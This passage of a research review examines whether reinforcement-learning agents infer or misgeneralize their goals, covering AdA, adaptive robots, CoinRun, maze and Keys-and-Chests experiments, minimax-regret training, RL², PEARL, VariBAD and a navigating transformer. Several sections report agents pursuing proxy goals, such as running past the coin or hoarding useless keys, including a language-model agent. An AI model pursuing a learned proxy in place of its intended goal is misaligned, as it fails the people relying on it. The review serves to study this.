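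In one pair of tasks, AdA's behavior seemed to conflict with its stated goal. The tasks use the same map, where a cube is visible from the starting point but out of sight by the time the agent has to choose between two paths. The right-hand path is correct if the goal is the yellow cube, and the left-hand path is correct if it is the black cube. With only a few trials, AdA did worse on the yellow version because it tended to go to the black cube.

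Bauer and colleagues suggest that training may have left AdA with a bias towards black cubes or towards objects on its left. A bias towards black cubes would be a goal from training that partly overrides the stated one, while a bias towards the left would be a flaw in navigation. The two tasks change the goal and the direction together, so we can't tell from them which bias it is. Swapping the positions of the cubes while still asking for the yellow one would distinguish the two.

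The problem went away after a demonstration, in which an expert controlled the avatar for the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA took over in the second trial and went to the yellow cube. But the demonstration showed AdA both which object gives reward and which path leads to it, so it could have corrected either bias. It may also have reminded AdA of the layout, since AdA had to remember where a hidden cube was. The evidence also comes from only one pair of tasks, and we can't tell from the scores on the black version how AdA would have treated a black cube on the right.

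### Robots that adapt to new conditions and take commands

More recent controllers infer dynamics from longer memories and on a wider range of robots. *LocoFormer* (2025) describes a transformer trained to control many different robot bodies under very wide domain randomization. Earlier controllers remembered only a few hundred milliseconds of experience, but LocoFormer can also draw on earlier trials, as AdA does. When tested on ranges of physics parameters twice as wide as those in training, it kept adapting for several seconds.

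*RAPTOR* (2025) presents a recurrent policy that can fly many types of quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, without retraining for each one. The policy has to infer the drone's dynamics in flight by testing how it responds, quickly enough to avoid a crash. This is exploration in the Bayes-adaptive sense, but the hidden variable is the drone's dynamics, not its goal.

*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports a quadrotor experiment similar in design to the robot hand tests. Once a real drone was following its path steadily, the researchers changed the wind but kept the path the same. An encoder network summarized the most recent stretch of flight, and the policy used this summary to adjust its control. If the new wind came from a direction the system had already learned to represent, the drone recovered within about a second, with no change to the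 policy's weights. A competing method, which had to refit its model to the new wind, took about five seconds.

In *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), a legged robot's goal changes during a run. Every 10 seconds for 1,000 seconds, the robot receives a new velocity command specifying how fast to move forwards and sideways and how fast to turn. It doesn't need to infer the goal because it receives each command directly. It needs to infer only the physics, such as a 15 kg load on its back or slippery ground.

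The same work also compares narrow and wide ranges of randomized physics. A policy trained on a narrow range slipped and fell in about half of the slippery-ground tests. RMA (rapid motor adaptation), an established method for estimating conditions from recent experience, tended to move too cautiously when its training range was wide. Such caution can get a robot across a surface it has not identified, just as the slow, firm push works on both light and heavy objects. Better evidence that an agent infers the physics comes from tests that change the physics partway through and look for a slowdown followed by recovery, as with the robot hand and the drone's wind.

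### Paying for something other than the stated goal

None of these experiments separated the goal the agent is told from the outcome that earns reward. An experiment could do so by changing either one while keeping the other fixed.

| Agent | What researchers changed | Same stated goal, different reward | Same reward, different stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm (Peng and colleagues) | Physics, with a packet of chips under the puck | Show target A, reward target B | Reward target A, show target B |
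| Hand (Akkaya and colleagues) | Memory, physics, a joint | Show red face up, reward blue face up | Reward red face up, show blue face up |
| AdA (Bauer and colleagues) | Hidden rules and maps | State "hold a black cube", reward holding a purple sphere | Reward holding a black cube, state "hold a purple sphere" |
| Legged robot (*Beyond Domain Randomization*) | Load and ground | Command forward movement, reward sideways movement | Reward forward movement, command sideways movement |
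| Quadrotor (*Continual Robot Policy Learning via Variational Neural Dynamics*) | Wind | Assign a figure-eight path, reward a circle | Reward a figure-eight path, assign a circle |

Because the arm never sees its rewards, it would certainly keep pushing the puck to the stated target in the first test, and only the researchers' scoring would change. The reverse test would show whether the arm pushes the puck to whatever target it is given, which it almost certainly does within the region where it trained.

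The hand is slightly more complicated because it can tell indirectly when it has succeeded. In training, a new subgoal always appeared once the hand reached the current one. Suppose the goal input shows the red face up, but researchers reward turning the blue face up and show the next subgoal only after that happens. The hand would bring the red face to the top and no new subgoal would appear, which never happened in training. An agent could use that as evidence that it had the wrong goal, even without a reward channel. Researchers would therefore need to decide in advance whether the next subgoal should depend on the stated outcome or the rewarded one.

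Even an agent that is told its goal may have learned part of that goal in training. In the block task, every training target had one face pointing straight up, and the input specified only which of these orientations to reach. The policy may have learned to always leave the block lying flat and to use the input only to choose among the flat orientations. A target tilted by 45 degrees would test this, although a failure could also mean that the hand lacks the skill to hold a block at that angle.

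AdA is the more interesting case because its reward channel makes the result of the first test hard to predict. Suppose the description says to hold a black cube, but only a purple sphere earns reward. AdA makes the cube, holds it and receives no reward, which never happened in training. It might keep holding the cube, try other combinations as if it had misunderstood the rules, or look for something else that earns reward. Only the last of these would be goal inference.

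A search for the right rule could look much like a search for the right goal, so it would be best to make all the rules visible for this test. The purple sphere should also be somewhere AdA is likely to pick it up early. If AdA never touches the sphere, we can learn little from its failure to switch goals, because it has had no evidence for the new goal. If it earns reward for holding the sphere in the first trial and still goes back to making black cubes in the sixth, it is following the description and disregarding the reward.

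## Do agents trained on randomized maps learn which object is the goal?

AdA and the robots received a description of their goal at every step. Other researchers give the agent no description and train it in mazes or video-game levels with a new map in every episode. They always reward the same thing, such as touching a coin, so the agent has to acquire its goal from training.

In these experiments, the rewarded object always appears together with some other feature during training. For instance, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "touch the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" both earn full reward on every training map, however many there are. The researchers then test the agent on new maps where the coin is somewhere else, and record whether it heads for the coin or the right-hand end.

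The reward rule is the same in training and in the test, so the test can show which goal the agent acquired in training, but not whether it can infer a goal during an episode.

### The coin at the end of the level

The agent that Langosco and colleagues saw run past the coin had trained on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, a Procgen game in which touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Training on so many different levels taught it to get through new ones, but in every training level the coin was next to a wall at the right-hand end.

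They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels. Randomizing it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. At 2%, an agent that ignores the coin loses at most 0.2 of a possible 10 points per episode on average, so a small gain in average reward was enough to change the goal the agents learned.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and varied how far from the end of the level the coin could be. They found that placing coins at random within the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to collect coins placed anywhere in the level.

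Their agents trained with the coin always at the end ignored it, as in the original experiment. These agents scored about the same when the coin was invisible, so they probably got their rewards by running into it by accident. The network had a recurrent layer, so an agent could in principle have reached the end, found no reward and gone back for the coin it had passed. An agent that often did this would have scored higher when the coin was visible. But reaching the end had always brought a reward in training, so the agents had never had a reason to practise going back.

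It is harder to say exactly what the original agent was pursuing. To test whether it was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply moving right, Langosco and colleagues let it walk through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it got there. Their algorithm, PPO, also trains a critic, a part of the network that predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. So the policy, which chooses the agent's actions, and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the policy moving right and the critic predicting reward near the wall.

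### Place, colour and shape

In one of their maze experiments, a mouse had to reach cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. Agents did better on fully randomized mazes as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. So varying the goal's position a little does not always work as well as it did in CoinRun.

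In another maze experiment, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so it could not find the line by going to a fixed position. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead, and the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Going to the gem is a mistake only if the designers meant "reach the line", because "reach the yellow thing" fits the training equally well.

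The obvious explanation is that the agent learned to look for a colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training over 1,000 agents in a simplified 5 × 5 maze. They also redrew the objects, because shrinking the images for the original network had made the line disappear about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time.

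They first trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but several navigated well and had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many preferred it to the gem.

Their explanation is that an agent's apparent preference for colour or shape can depend on chance, because of how the network receives images. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow shows up in both the red and the green grids, so a network can learn to find a yellow line using either one, and nothing in training favours one over the other. If it relies on the red grid, it will miss a green line and go to the yellow gem. If it relies on the green grid, it can see both objects, and may choose the line because its shape is familiar too. The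 evidence for this account is good but incomplete. On black backgrounds, the agents' preference between a green and a red line explained just over half the variation in their preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

In another set of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing a single agent therefore shows that agent's goal, but another run of the same training might produce an agent with a different goal.

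### Objects that are only useful

An agent can also learn to prefer something that helped it get the reward. In a game called Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

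Shah and colleagues found a similar effect in a grid world where the agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters hit it, and can pick up shields that destroy them. They trained some agents on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and so collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included some time without monsters, behaved almost the same as agents trained on 200-step episodes.

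Language models can also pursue useless keys. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent always succeeded in a grid world where it needed a key to open a door. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In a maze with a choice of paths, it favoured the one with a useless key and picked the key up 67.3% of the time. The model may have learned from text that keys are usually worth having, so this result does not show that it learned to value them in the grid worlds.

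### A feature that triggers a goal

If training is consistent with several goals, an agent may not settle on one of them. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) studied a simple environment where the designers could specify some goals through an explicit input but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often with no apparent reason for the choice. Dorn et al. suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal the agent pursues, and call this implicit goal conditioning.

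Suppose a mouse trains in mazes where the cheese always lies on a dish, and a random half of the mazes have dark walls. In the test, the cheese and the dish are in different places, and the mouse goes to the dish when the walls are dark and to the cheese when they are light. This could easily look like goal inference, because the mouse changes its goal in response to what it observes.

The colour of the walls was random, so dark walls are not evidence that the dish earns reward. They should not change the mouse's belief about the goal, just as the feel of the brakes shouldn't change a driver's belief about the address when the two are independent. Dark walls change the mouse's goal anyway, because of how its network happens to respond to a combination it never met in training, so the mouse is not inferring its goal from them.

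The failed key press in the corridor was different because it usually meant that the reward was at the right end. An agent that used it to choose an end was inferring its goal. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart just by watching the agent change its goal. They also need to know how often the feature occurred with each goal in training.

### Choosing the levels where the agent does worst

The CoinRun results suggest that designers could reduce goal misgeneralization by including some training levels that separate the intended goal from its substitutes. But they may not know what the substitutes are, and such levels may be rare. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether a training method could find these levels automatically.

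They describe a family of levels with a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, and a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible score on the true goal. A small fraction α of levels are distinguishing during training, and a larger fraction β are afterward.

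Standard training never quite reaches the highest average reward, so suppose it ends with a policy whose average total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within ε of the best. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, one of the policies that meet this standard pursues the proxy goal perfectly and, after training, scores on average more than βC below the best on the true goal. A policy that always pursues the proxy meets the standard because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem shows that such a policy is possible, but whether training produces it depends on what the network learns most easily.

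The alternative is to minimize regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score on that level. In minimax-regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Suppose the agent in the corridor, where the left end holds the reward in 98% of episodes, can now see which end holds it. An agent that always goes left falls only 0.02 short of the best average score, but its regret is 1.0 when the reward is on the right, so the adversary would keep choosing those episodes.

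Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average score after training, however common distinguishing levels become. This holds because the policy can see the whole level, so some policy has no regret on any level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and any policy within ε of it has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels.

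The guarantee is weaker when part of the level is hidden, which is when the agent needs to infer the goal. If the corridor agent can't see which end holds the reward, it has to search and will sometimes try the wrong end first. Its best strategy is to pick the first end at random, which still leaves an expected regret of 0.25 compared with an agent that knows where the reward is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound for such environments has to allow for this unavoidable regret. They assume that the adversary can find or create distinguishing levels and that the reward in those levels correctly reflects the true goal.

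### What happened in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three grid worlds based on the earlier maze games, using networks without memory. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels. With plain domain randomization, the share needed to learn the true goal varied between games. The table compares these results with those from CoinRun.

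| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed with plain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun (Langosco and colleagues) | Touch the coin | Move right | 2% was enough (they tried no smaller share) |
| Cheese in the Corner (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
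| Keys and Chests (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

Below these shares, agents in the grid worlds still did well on non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. Training for much longer helped only slightly in Cheese on a Dish, the only game for which longer training was reported.

They compared this with two methods that choose levels by regret. One, a form of prioritized level replay, stores the levels where the agent's regret is highest and trains on those. The other, ACCEL, also creates similar levels by making small random edits to the stored ones. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score on each level. The practical estimate is the highest score any version of the agent has achieved there. The researchers also tried computing the true best score with a graph algorithm, which is possible only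 because the games are simple.

Choosing levels by regret usually made distinguishing levels much more common in training. In Cheese in the Corner, agents trained with every regret-based method learned to go to the cheese when only 1% of the underlying levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exact best scores worked in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 0.001%.

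The other combinations failed when distinguishing levels became too rare. A method that replays levels can't replay one it hasn't encountered, and ACCEL's edits in the main experiments never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. When edits could do this, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if the original training distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

The worst failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than plain randomization. In a level with many keys and few chests, an agent rarely gets a high score by chance, so the best score on record underestimates what is achievable. The agent's regret then looks small even when it is wasting time on keys, and the adversary chooses other levels. Minimax regret looks promising for instilling the intended goal, but the good results depend on knowing how well an agent could do,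 which is difficult to estimate in more complex environments.

Even when the method succeeds, the agent's goal is better but still fixed. The mouse can see the cheese and learns over many episodes to go to it. If the reward moved to the dish, this training would not have prepared the mouse to notice.

### A single ranking of objects

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents' goals generalize to objects they never trained on. They trained agents in randomly generated 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on two in sequence.

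Their test included 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach. For each of the 276 possible pairs, they ran an agent in 100 mazes containing both objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. They did this for 108 agents: 12 that had trained on one object and 96 that had trained on two in sequence.

To see whether an agent's choices were consistent, they gave each object a single score, as in chess ratings. The model predicts that the agent will choose A over B with probability

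1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. So most of an agent's choices follow a single ranking, even though its training never required it to choose between these objects. The scores describe the agent's choices but don't show that the network contains a ranking.

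Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour did, unlike in the earlier maze with the yellow line. The experiments used different drawings and colours, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results show how much such details and the random seed can matter. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, but argue that the large number of similar agents partly makes up for this.

Agents trained on one object and then another also kept valuing features of the first, even if the second had none of them. If the two objects shared a feature, agents came to value it more, and they learned to value the second object's new feature less than they otherwise would have. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross may learn to value crosses less than if the diamond had been black. The order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

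They explain these effects with a model that replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object's score is φ · Sw, where φ lists the object's features and S is a matrix describing how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how they confuse one with another. Training on a goal then changes w approximately as follows:

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] × Sᵀφ

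Here 1/τ is the score the goal reaches by the end of training. The bracketed expression is proportional to how far the goal's current score falls short of it. If a red cross already scores highly because the agent values red, the shortfall is small, so the agent learns little about crosses. The update also moves w only along Sᵀφ, so anything the agent learned earlier outside this direction stays the same.

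The extended data cover 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The model uses 57 fitted parameters for all of them. When fitted only to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well, so order has a real effect but explains only a small part of the differences between agents. All the agents used the same type of network and training algorithm, in one kind of maze.

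### Adapting to the map without learning what pays

These agents do find their way through unfamiliar maps while keeping fairly stable preferences over objects. In most cases, though, they don't infer the layout in the way AdA or the robots did. Brown and Young's agents receive an image showing the maze's walls and objects, and the mouse in the minimax-regret experiments also sees the layout directly. These agents have learned a general skill for getting to a place they can see.

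The agents' preferences changed when the researchers trained them further, which alters the weights. Brown and Young did not set out to test whether experience within an episode could also change them, and their design can't show this. The agent's only input is an image, so it receives no reward signal. An episode also ends at the first object the agent reaches, so it can't act on what happened there. An agent that would give up on red crosses after one unrewarded visit could score exactly the same on all 276 pairs as an agent that would keep returning to them forever.

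## Do agents trained with varying rewards learn to infer the goal?

The maze agents that Brown and Young tested could not infer a goal during an episode, because they never saw their rewards. Other researchers change the rewarded outcome between tasks and give the agent its past rewards as an input. Agents trained this way learn to infer the goal in simple tasks, and a few experiments confirm that they use the rewards to do it. The evidence is weaker when the physics or the map also varies, because most of those experiments report only the total reward.

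### Recurrent networks that see their rewards

RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, feeds past actions and rewards into a recurrent network that keeps its hidden state until the task changes. Training adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all the episodes of a task. An agent that finds the rewarded outcome early can return to it in every later episode, so the objective implicitly encourages quick exploration, as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* points out.

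In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used nearly the same design and checked whether the reward input matters. Their simplest task was a bandit with two levers, each with its own unknown chance of giving a reward. Over 100 pulls, the trained network did better than two standard bandit algorithms and somewhat worse than the Gittins index. When they removed only the reward input, the network did no better than chance. This fits the belief formula. Bandit tasks differ only in their rewards, so nothing else the network observes is evidence about which lever is better.

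In another of their bandits, an agent gives up immediate reward to learn its goal. The bandit has eleven levers and lasts five pulls. One of the first ten levers pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh always pays between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which lever pays 5 (a reward of 0.2 means the second lever, for example). Pulling the eleventh lever first earns 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the others, but the agent can then collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the ten levers one by one and staying with the best once it is found would average 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever once and then pulled the right one for the rest of the episode.

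These bandits have no surroundings to learn about. Wang and colleagues also used a task with transitions, adapted from neuroscience. The agent chooses between two actions, each of which usually leads to a different room. An action reaches its usual room 75% of the time and the other room 25% of the time. One room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and these probabilities switch between the rooms at random from episode to episode. The transition probabilities never change, so training can store them in the weights, and the agent only has to infer which room is more likely to give a reward.

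An unusual transition shows whether the agent infers the goal. Suppose the second action leads to the first action's usual room, and the agent is rewarded there. An agent that repeats rewarded actions will choose the second action again, but one that has inferred that this room is the good one will switch to the first action, which usually leads there. The network switched. Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern of choices has other possible explanations, but the network again fell to chance without the reward input.

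Their closest test of goal inference separately from layout is based on Harry Harlow's 1949 experiments with monkeys. The agent sees two photographs side by side and chooses one by turning its view towards it. For up to ten choices, the same photograph earns a reward of 1 and the other −1. The photographs swap sides at random between choices, so repeating a movement doesn't help. A well-trained network needed only one observed reward to identify the goal. From the second choice onwards, it always picked the rewarded photograph, even if its first choice had been wrong and even though it had never seen either photograph in training.

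Even with the best training settings, only 43% of random seeds reached this level with one version of the network and 26% with a simpler version. Duan and colleagues also found that training, rather than the network, limited performance on their hardest bandit, since the same kind of network matched the Gittins index strategy when trained to imitate it.

What an agent treats as evidence about the goal also depends on its training. Wang and colleagues trained some agents on pairs of levers whose chances of reward always summed to 1, so a failure on one lever was evidence for the other. Compared with agents trained on unrelated levers, these agents did better when tested on such pairs but worse when tested on unrelated levers.

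### Training a network to hold a belief

RL² leaves the network to work out for itself what to remember. Other methods train part of the agent specifically to estimate which task it is in. Humplik and colleagues use the fact that the designers know the true task during training, even though the agent doesn't. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a task, let the agent act in it, and record what happens.
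2. Train a recurrent network, the belief network, to predict a description of the task (such as the target's location) from each stretch of the record.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with the belief network's internal summary as an extra input.

Training tasks appear in the proportions given by Bayes' rule, so the best possible prediction is the true belief. After training, the agent no longer needs the descriptions. The belief formula doesn't depend on how the agent chose its actions, so the belief network can learn from recordings made by earlier versions of the policy.

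Most of their tasks hide only the goal. For example, a simulated cheetah has to run at an unknown speed, or a rolling ball has to find a target somewhere on a semicircle. In another task, the ball gets random rewards that become more frequent as it approaches a hidden target, so it must average many noisy rewards to estimate its distance. In all the harder environments, agents with a belief network trained on task descriptions outperformed agents without such supervision, including a baseline much like RL².

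Their most difficult task, Numpad, requires the ball to visit tiles in a 3 × 3 grid in a hidden order. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each longer part of the sequence. The belief network's predictions show the inference directly. After the agent had found the first two tiles, the network put its probability for the third on neighbouring tiles, because every training sequence moved between neighbours. But the tiles also light up while the ball is following the right order, which gives the agent a second cue to the goal, so the results don't show how much it relied on rewards. Even with over 600 training sequences, agents did worse on new sequences than on those they had trained on.

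The method called PEARL does without descriptions. Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables*, represent the task by a short list of numbers, z, and compute a belief about z from the steps so far:

q(z | experience) ∝ ∏ Ψ(z | s, a, s′, r)

For each step, a network converts the state, action, next state and reward into a normal distribution Ψ over z. Multiplying these distributions gives the belief about z, which narrows as steps accumulate and does not depend on their order. Training adjusts the network so that z helps to predict future reward, with a penalty for storing more in z than necessary. The same z has to describe differences in both reward and physics, and the design does not separate them.

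PEARL explores by posterior sampling. It draws one z from its belief, acts for a whole episode as if that were the true task, and then updates the belief. In the corridor where each end holds the reward half the time, such an agent would walk to one end and stop if it found nothing, earning 0.25 on average in the first episode. The agent that goes on to try the other end earns 0.50. Humplik and colleagues saw the same difference on the semicircle. Their agent swept along as much of the arc as it could in each episode and skipped the parts it had already searched, while PEARL tried a single point per episode. Both were inferring the goal, but PEARL was slower because of how it acted on its belief.

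### VariBAD

Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, also do without descriptions, but they train the belief by prediction. A recurrent network reads the states, actions and rewards so far and outputs a normal distribution over a short list of numbers, m. This distribution, q_t, is the belief after t steps. A second network, the decoder, tries to predict the whole record of the task from m, including steps that the agent has not yet taken. The policy receives the current state and the belief. Training maximizes

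L = E[ J + λ Σ_t ELBO_t ]

ELBO_t = E_{m ~ q_t}[ log p(τ | m) ] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

Here J is the policy's expected reward, E is an average (over tasks in the first line and over the belief in the second), and λ sets how much prediction counts. The record of states and rewards is τ. KL measures the difference between two distributions, so the last term discourages the belief from changing more than the new evidence justifies. (In practice, they train the belief and the policy separately, which is faster and worked as well.)

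The prediction term divides in the same way as the belief formula:

log p(τ | m) = log p(s₀ | m) + Σ [ log p(s′ | s, a, m) + log p(r | s, a, s′, m) ]

The first term in the sum encourages m to encode the dynamics and layout, and the second encourages it to encode the goal. Predicting future steps matters because an agent can describe its past without knowing anything about places it hasn't visited. To predict the rewards there, the belief has to represent the remaining possibilities.

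Zintgraf and colleagues tested this in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden goal cell. The agent starts in one corner, gets −0.1 for each step on an ordinary cell and 1 for each step on the goal, and returns to the corner every 15 steps. It trains to maximize reward over four such episodes. Nothing marks the goal, and movement works the same way in every task, so the agent only has to infer which cell earns reward.

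The decoder shows the agent's belief about where the goal is. At first, it predicts some chance of reward at every cell where the goal could be. The chance falls to zero at each cell the agent visits without a reward, and the agent searches the others. Once the agent finds the goal, the belief narrows almost to a single point. From the second episode onwards, an agent that calculated the Bayes-optimal search did as well as one told the goal. VariBAD reached that level in the third episode, and posterior sampling in the sixth.

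RL² also came very close to the optimal strategy in this grid, so goal inference doesn't require an explicit belief. VariBAD learned the exact Bayes-optimal solution in 4 of 20 training runs, and RL² in none. Zintgraf and colleagues also ran both agents for six episodes, two more than in training. RL²'s performance fell after the fourth episode, and they suspect that its hidden state became unstable, while VariBAD's belief remained stable.

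### What the running benchmarks vary

Many papers on these methods use the same simulated animals and robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Some tasks change only the reward. For example, an ant or a cheetah has to run forwards or backwards, or a cheetah has to match a target speed. Others change only the physics, for example by randomizing the physical parameters of a two-legged walker. Zintgraf and colleagues ran VariBAD and RL² on both types and compared them with an agent that was told the task. Duan and colleagues varied rewards and transitions independently, but in small abstract environments.

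| Tasks | Dynamics | Goal | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant or cheetah, direction (Zintgraf and colleagues) | Fixed | Forwards or backwards | Both methods adapted in the first episode, but RL² did worse on the cheetah |
| Cheetah, speed (Zintgraf and colleagues) | Fixed | Varies | Both adapted in the first episode, but RL² could lose performance later |
| Walker (Zintgraf and colleagues) | Vary | Fixed | Both adapted in the first episode |
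| Random decision processes (Duan and colleagues) | Vary | Varies independently | RL² beat all the comparison algorithms over 10 episodes and lost to the best of them over 100 |

Within a single episode, VariBAD came close to the performance of an agent that was told the task. PEARL, which tests one guess per episode, did not start to do well until the third. Two methods that adapt by changing their weights needed much more experience.

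The same method handles both types of task, but its scores are weak evidence of what it inferred. The direction tasks have only two possible goals, and an early reward can reveal which one applies. In the speed task, Zintgraf and colleagues point out that a cheetah already running at the right speed can infer its goal from its own velocity. A network can then rely on velocity instead of remembering the goal. This may be why RL² got worse when the simulator put the cheetah back at the start with a very low velocity, which removed that cue.

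The walker is harder to interpret. Zintgraf and colleagues trained the decoder to predict only rewards in all four MuJoCo tasks, and found that this worked better even for the walker, where only the physics varied. In the general form of the method, the reward predictor takes the states before and after each step as input. If every walker earns reward by the same rule, those states may be enough to predict the reward, and training would do little to make m encode the physics. The walker may still infer its physics, or it may have learned one gait that suits many bodies.

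The random decision processes are the only family of the four that varies rewards and transitions independently. Each has ten states and five actions. Duan and colleagues drew the average reward for each action in each state from one distribution and the transition probabilities from another. With ten episodes of ten steps, RL² earned a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best algorithm designed for such problems and 100.1 for random actions. With 100 episodes, RL² earned 1913.7 and the best of the designed algorithms earned 1973.9. RL² probably does well with little data because it starts exploiting what it knows sooner. We can't tell from these totals how much of the reward came from learning which actions earn reward and how much came from learning where actions lead.

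By contrast, only the layout varies in the red-block mazes that Duan and colleagues built. In small mazes, the agent's successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, but in some mazes it forgot where the block was and searched again. The shorter paths are good evidence of layout inference, but not of goal inference.

### A transformer that builds a map and then finds the reward

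Scores alone can't show how an agent separates the different things it infers, but looking inside the network can help. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained transformers on two kinds of navigation task and studied how the networks use the record of earlier steps.

Their transformer receives the record of a mostly random walk rather than exploring for itself. Each entry lists a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The transformer then receives a query state and must predict the best action there. It trains on the correct answers, which the designers can calculate because they know where the reward is. Although this is supervised learning, the resulting agent adapts to a new task with fixed weights.

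One set of tasks uses a 5 × 5 grid with the reward in a different cell each time. The grid keeps its shape, but the appearance of its cells changes. Each cell is represented by a random list of ten numbers, and nearby cells have similar lists. The network therefore has to work out which appearance belongs to which cell, as well as which cell gives the reward. The other tasks use branching mazes with up to 127 junctions and the reward at the end of a branch. Both the branching pattern and the reward's location vary in training, and the test maze has every possible branch.

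In new grids, the network did almost as well as possible once its record contained a single reward. Standard Q-learning, a method that gradually updates estimates of how good each action is, did worse with the same record. After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest one in over 60% of tests, often through cells that weren't in its record. Random choices would have taken the shortest route 2% of the time.

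To see how it does this, Fang and Rajan compared the network's internal states for different cells. With one step in the record, these states were in no particular order. With 250 steps, they formed a pattern that matched the real grid, and the patterns from different grids lined up even though the cells looked different. By the second of the three layers, a simple decoder could read off the current position and the direction to the reward. Blocking the network's access in that layer to entries near the current cell or the reward hurt its decisions, but blocking the entries in between did not. Fang and Rajan therefore suggest that the network builds a map from the recorded steps, calculates the direction of the reward and moves that way, without planning a path cell by cell.

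In the branching mazes, the best action from most junctions is to go back towards the root. Only the six junctions on the path from the root to the reward require a left or right turn. The network seems to trace this path backwards from the reward and mark the recorded steps that lie on it. When queried, it checks whether the current junction is on the marked path and, if not, heads for the root.

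Fang and Rajan then set every reward in the record to zero. In the grid, the map hardly changed. The main visible difference was that the network sometimes placed the rewarded cell farther from the others when rewards were present. In the branching mazes, their measure of how well the network's states matched the maze changed more, but plots still showed the branches clearly. They think the measure suits these mazes poorly. They report that without rewards, the network headed for the root from every other position in these mazes.

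This is some of the clearest evidence of an agent inferring its surroundings and its goal from different observations. The network inferred the map from the transitions and could still do so without the rewards, but it needed the rewards to turn towards the goal. Heading for the root is also the sensible default for an agent that doesn't know the goal, since it is right at all but six junctions. Some of the random walks never reached the reward, so the network had probably been trained on records without rewards. Its response to them may therefore be learned, and it doesn't show how an agent would react if missing rewards were new to it.

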